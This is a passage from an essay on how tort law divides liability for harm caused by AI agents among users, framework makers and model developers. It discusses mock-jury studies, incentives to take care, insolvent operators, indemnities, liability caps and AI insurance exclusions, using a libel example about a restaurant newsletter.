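Participants blamed the user much less once the AI chose the method, and their blame barely changed when the AI chose the goal as well. This is in tension with Yao's test, under which granting more autonomy raises the operator's share. Jurors with these intuitions might be lenient toward an operator because it had delegated so much. But the participants were judging an ordinary user with an innocent request, and had no evidence that the user had removed a safeguard or ignored a complaint. They also rated each party separately, so the scores are not shares of a loss.

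Carro and Lagnado also added a developer to the story. Participants rated the developer as highly causal and the user as less causal than before, but their ratings of the AI did not fall. When the AI consisted of a language model and a separate agentic tool, they saw the tool as the more important cause. A framework maker might therefore expect to bear a larger share of the damages than a model developer, as in the restaurant example, though participants rated the software, not the companies behind it.

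A real jury cannot assign a share of fault to an AI, so jurors who blame the software have to assign that share to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues tested who receives it by giving 199 American mock jurors two stories each, from a set of four that included a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI, and 36% gave the AI some. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it.

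Often, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company that supplied the AI. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. Because that range is so wide, the study is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens.

The stories also made it easy to blame the victims. In the kidnapping story, the scammer cloned a voice from a woman's TikTok videos, and her husband paid without checking that the call was real. Shambaugh did nothing comparable, so jurors would have less reason to shift blame to him. The risk of being blamed is greater for someone like Heyneman, who was both the user and the person who lost money.

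In the last stage, participants saw a calculator that converted their percentages into dollars under particular legal rules. Some of these rules have a "cliff", where, for example, a victim who reaches 50% of the fault may recover nothing. Few participants moved their percentages across a cliff after learning about it, and those who did gave other reasons. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could make anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly and severally liable without many jurors adjusting their findings to defeat the rule.

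This is a sensible proposal, but the evidence for it is thin. Two thirds of the participants learned one of four cliff rules, which is only about 33 people per rule. The participants also answered an online survey, while real jurors hear lawyers argue over the numbers and must persuade one another.

### Giving both sides a reason to take care

Dividing liability can also prevent harm if it gives both the operator and the developer a reason to take the precautions within their control. Suppose the restaurant newsletter has a 10% chance each year of causing a $300,000 loss if nobody takes precautions. Suppose also that the blogger could read each issue before it goes out, for $4,000 worth of time a year, and the framework maker could run a service that checks every claim against its source, for $14,000 a year.

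| Who takes precautions | Chance of harm | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Blogger | 6% | $18,000 | $4,000 | $22,000 |
| Framework maker | 4% | $12,000 | $14,000 | $26,000 |
| Both | 1% | $3,000 | $18,000 | $21,000 |

The total is lowest when both take care. If the law made only the framework maker liable, whatever the blogger did, the maker would run its checks but the blogger would have no financial reason to read anything, and the total would be $26,000. If only the blogger were liable, the blogger would read each issue but the maker would not spend its $14,000, and the total would be $22,000.

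Negligence with comparative fault can lead both the maker and the blogger to take care. If the maker runs its checks and the blogger does not read, the blogger is the only careless party and faces the whole expected loss of $12,000, so spending $4,000 on reading is cheaper. If the blogger reads and the maker does not check, the maker faces an expected loss of $18,000, so spending $14,000 on checks is cheaper. Neither result depends on whether a jury would have split a shared loss 55/35 or 35/55, because a party that takes reasonable care owes nothing.

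This is reassuring, since nobody can predict a jury's percentages very accurately. But it assumes that courts can tell who was careful. The restaurants also bear the remaining $3,000 of expected loss, because no one was negligent. A careful blogger who runs 50 such newsletters creates 50 times that risk and pays for none of it. Strict liability would make someone pay for that harm, which is the best economic argument for Vladeck's approach or the CLAIM Act.

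The arrangement also fails if the operator is poor. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. If the blogger has only $20,000, a 10% chance each year of losing it all is an expected loss of $2,000. A blogger who thinks only about money will not spend $4,000 to avoid that, and so will not read the newsletter.

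The framework maker's incentives depend on the rule for insolvent defendants. Suppose a jury would assign it 40% of the fault if both parties were careless. Under several-only liability, it faces 40% of $30,000, or $12,000 a year. That is less than its checks cost, so it skips them even though they would reduce the expected loss by $18,000. Under joint and several liability, it faces nearly the full $30,000 and runs the checks. So where many operators are hobbyists, several-only liability can weaken the developer's incentive to take care as well as leave victims unpaid.

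Under joint and several liability, a company that must pay the damages its poorest customers can't may raise its prices or refuse to serve them. A free project can't raise prices, but it could still require approval for risky actions unless the operator shows that they have insurance.

### Contracts and insurance

Companies can redistribute these costs among themselves after the jury's verdict, often under contracts signed long before anyone is hurt. Partly for this reason, Nguyen and colleagues treat the model's developer and the company that deploys it as a single defendant. That works for companies of similar size, but a small framework maker usually has to accept a large model developer's standard terms.

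A defendant can seek contribution without a contract. If the restaurant collects all $300,000 from the framework maker under joint and several liability, the maker can normally recover from the model developer whatever it paid beyond its own share. If the court divided the insolvent blogger's share between the two companies in proportion to their own shares, the model developer would owe $66,667, the same as under reallocation. Many states bar contribution claims against a party that has settled with the victim in good faith, which gives each defendant a reason to settle early.

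An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability. The framework's terms might require the blogger to indemnify the framework maker, in which case a solvent blogger would bear $270,000 instead of $165,000. The restaurant could still collect from the framework maker, which would then have to seek reimbursement from the blogger. The indemnity is worth nothing if the blogger is bankrupt, which is when the framework maker most needs it.

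A liability cap does the opposite by limiting what one company can recover from another. Suppose the model developer's contract caps its liability to the framework maker at one year's fees, or $5,000. The cap doesn't bind the restaurant, which never agreed to it. But if the restaurant collects everything from the framework maker, and the cap is broad enough to cover contribution claims, the maker can recover only $5,000 from the developer instead of $66,667. The maker would then bear about 98% of a loss for which the jury found it 35% responsible. The bills and laws that restrict such terms would matter most in this situation.

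Insurance exclusions do not bind the victim either, but they can leave the victim with nothing to collect. Businesses' general liability policies usually cover libel. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, one of which removes only the part of the coverage that includes libel. If the blogger's policy contains that exclusion, the blogger still owes $165,000 but has no insurer to pay it. Hobbyists often lack libel coverage even without an AI exclusion, because home insurance typically covers physical injury and property damage but not libel.

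An insurer that does cover agents can restore some of the incentive to be careful that operators lose when they have little money to pay damages. It can charge less to operators who keep approval steps switched on and save their logs, and refuse to cover those who let an agent publish text they haven't read. The blogger would then pay for carelessness through a higher premium each year, even with only $20,000 to lose. This works only if operators buy insurance, and few hobbyists will unless the law or the framework maker requires it.
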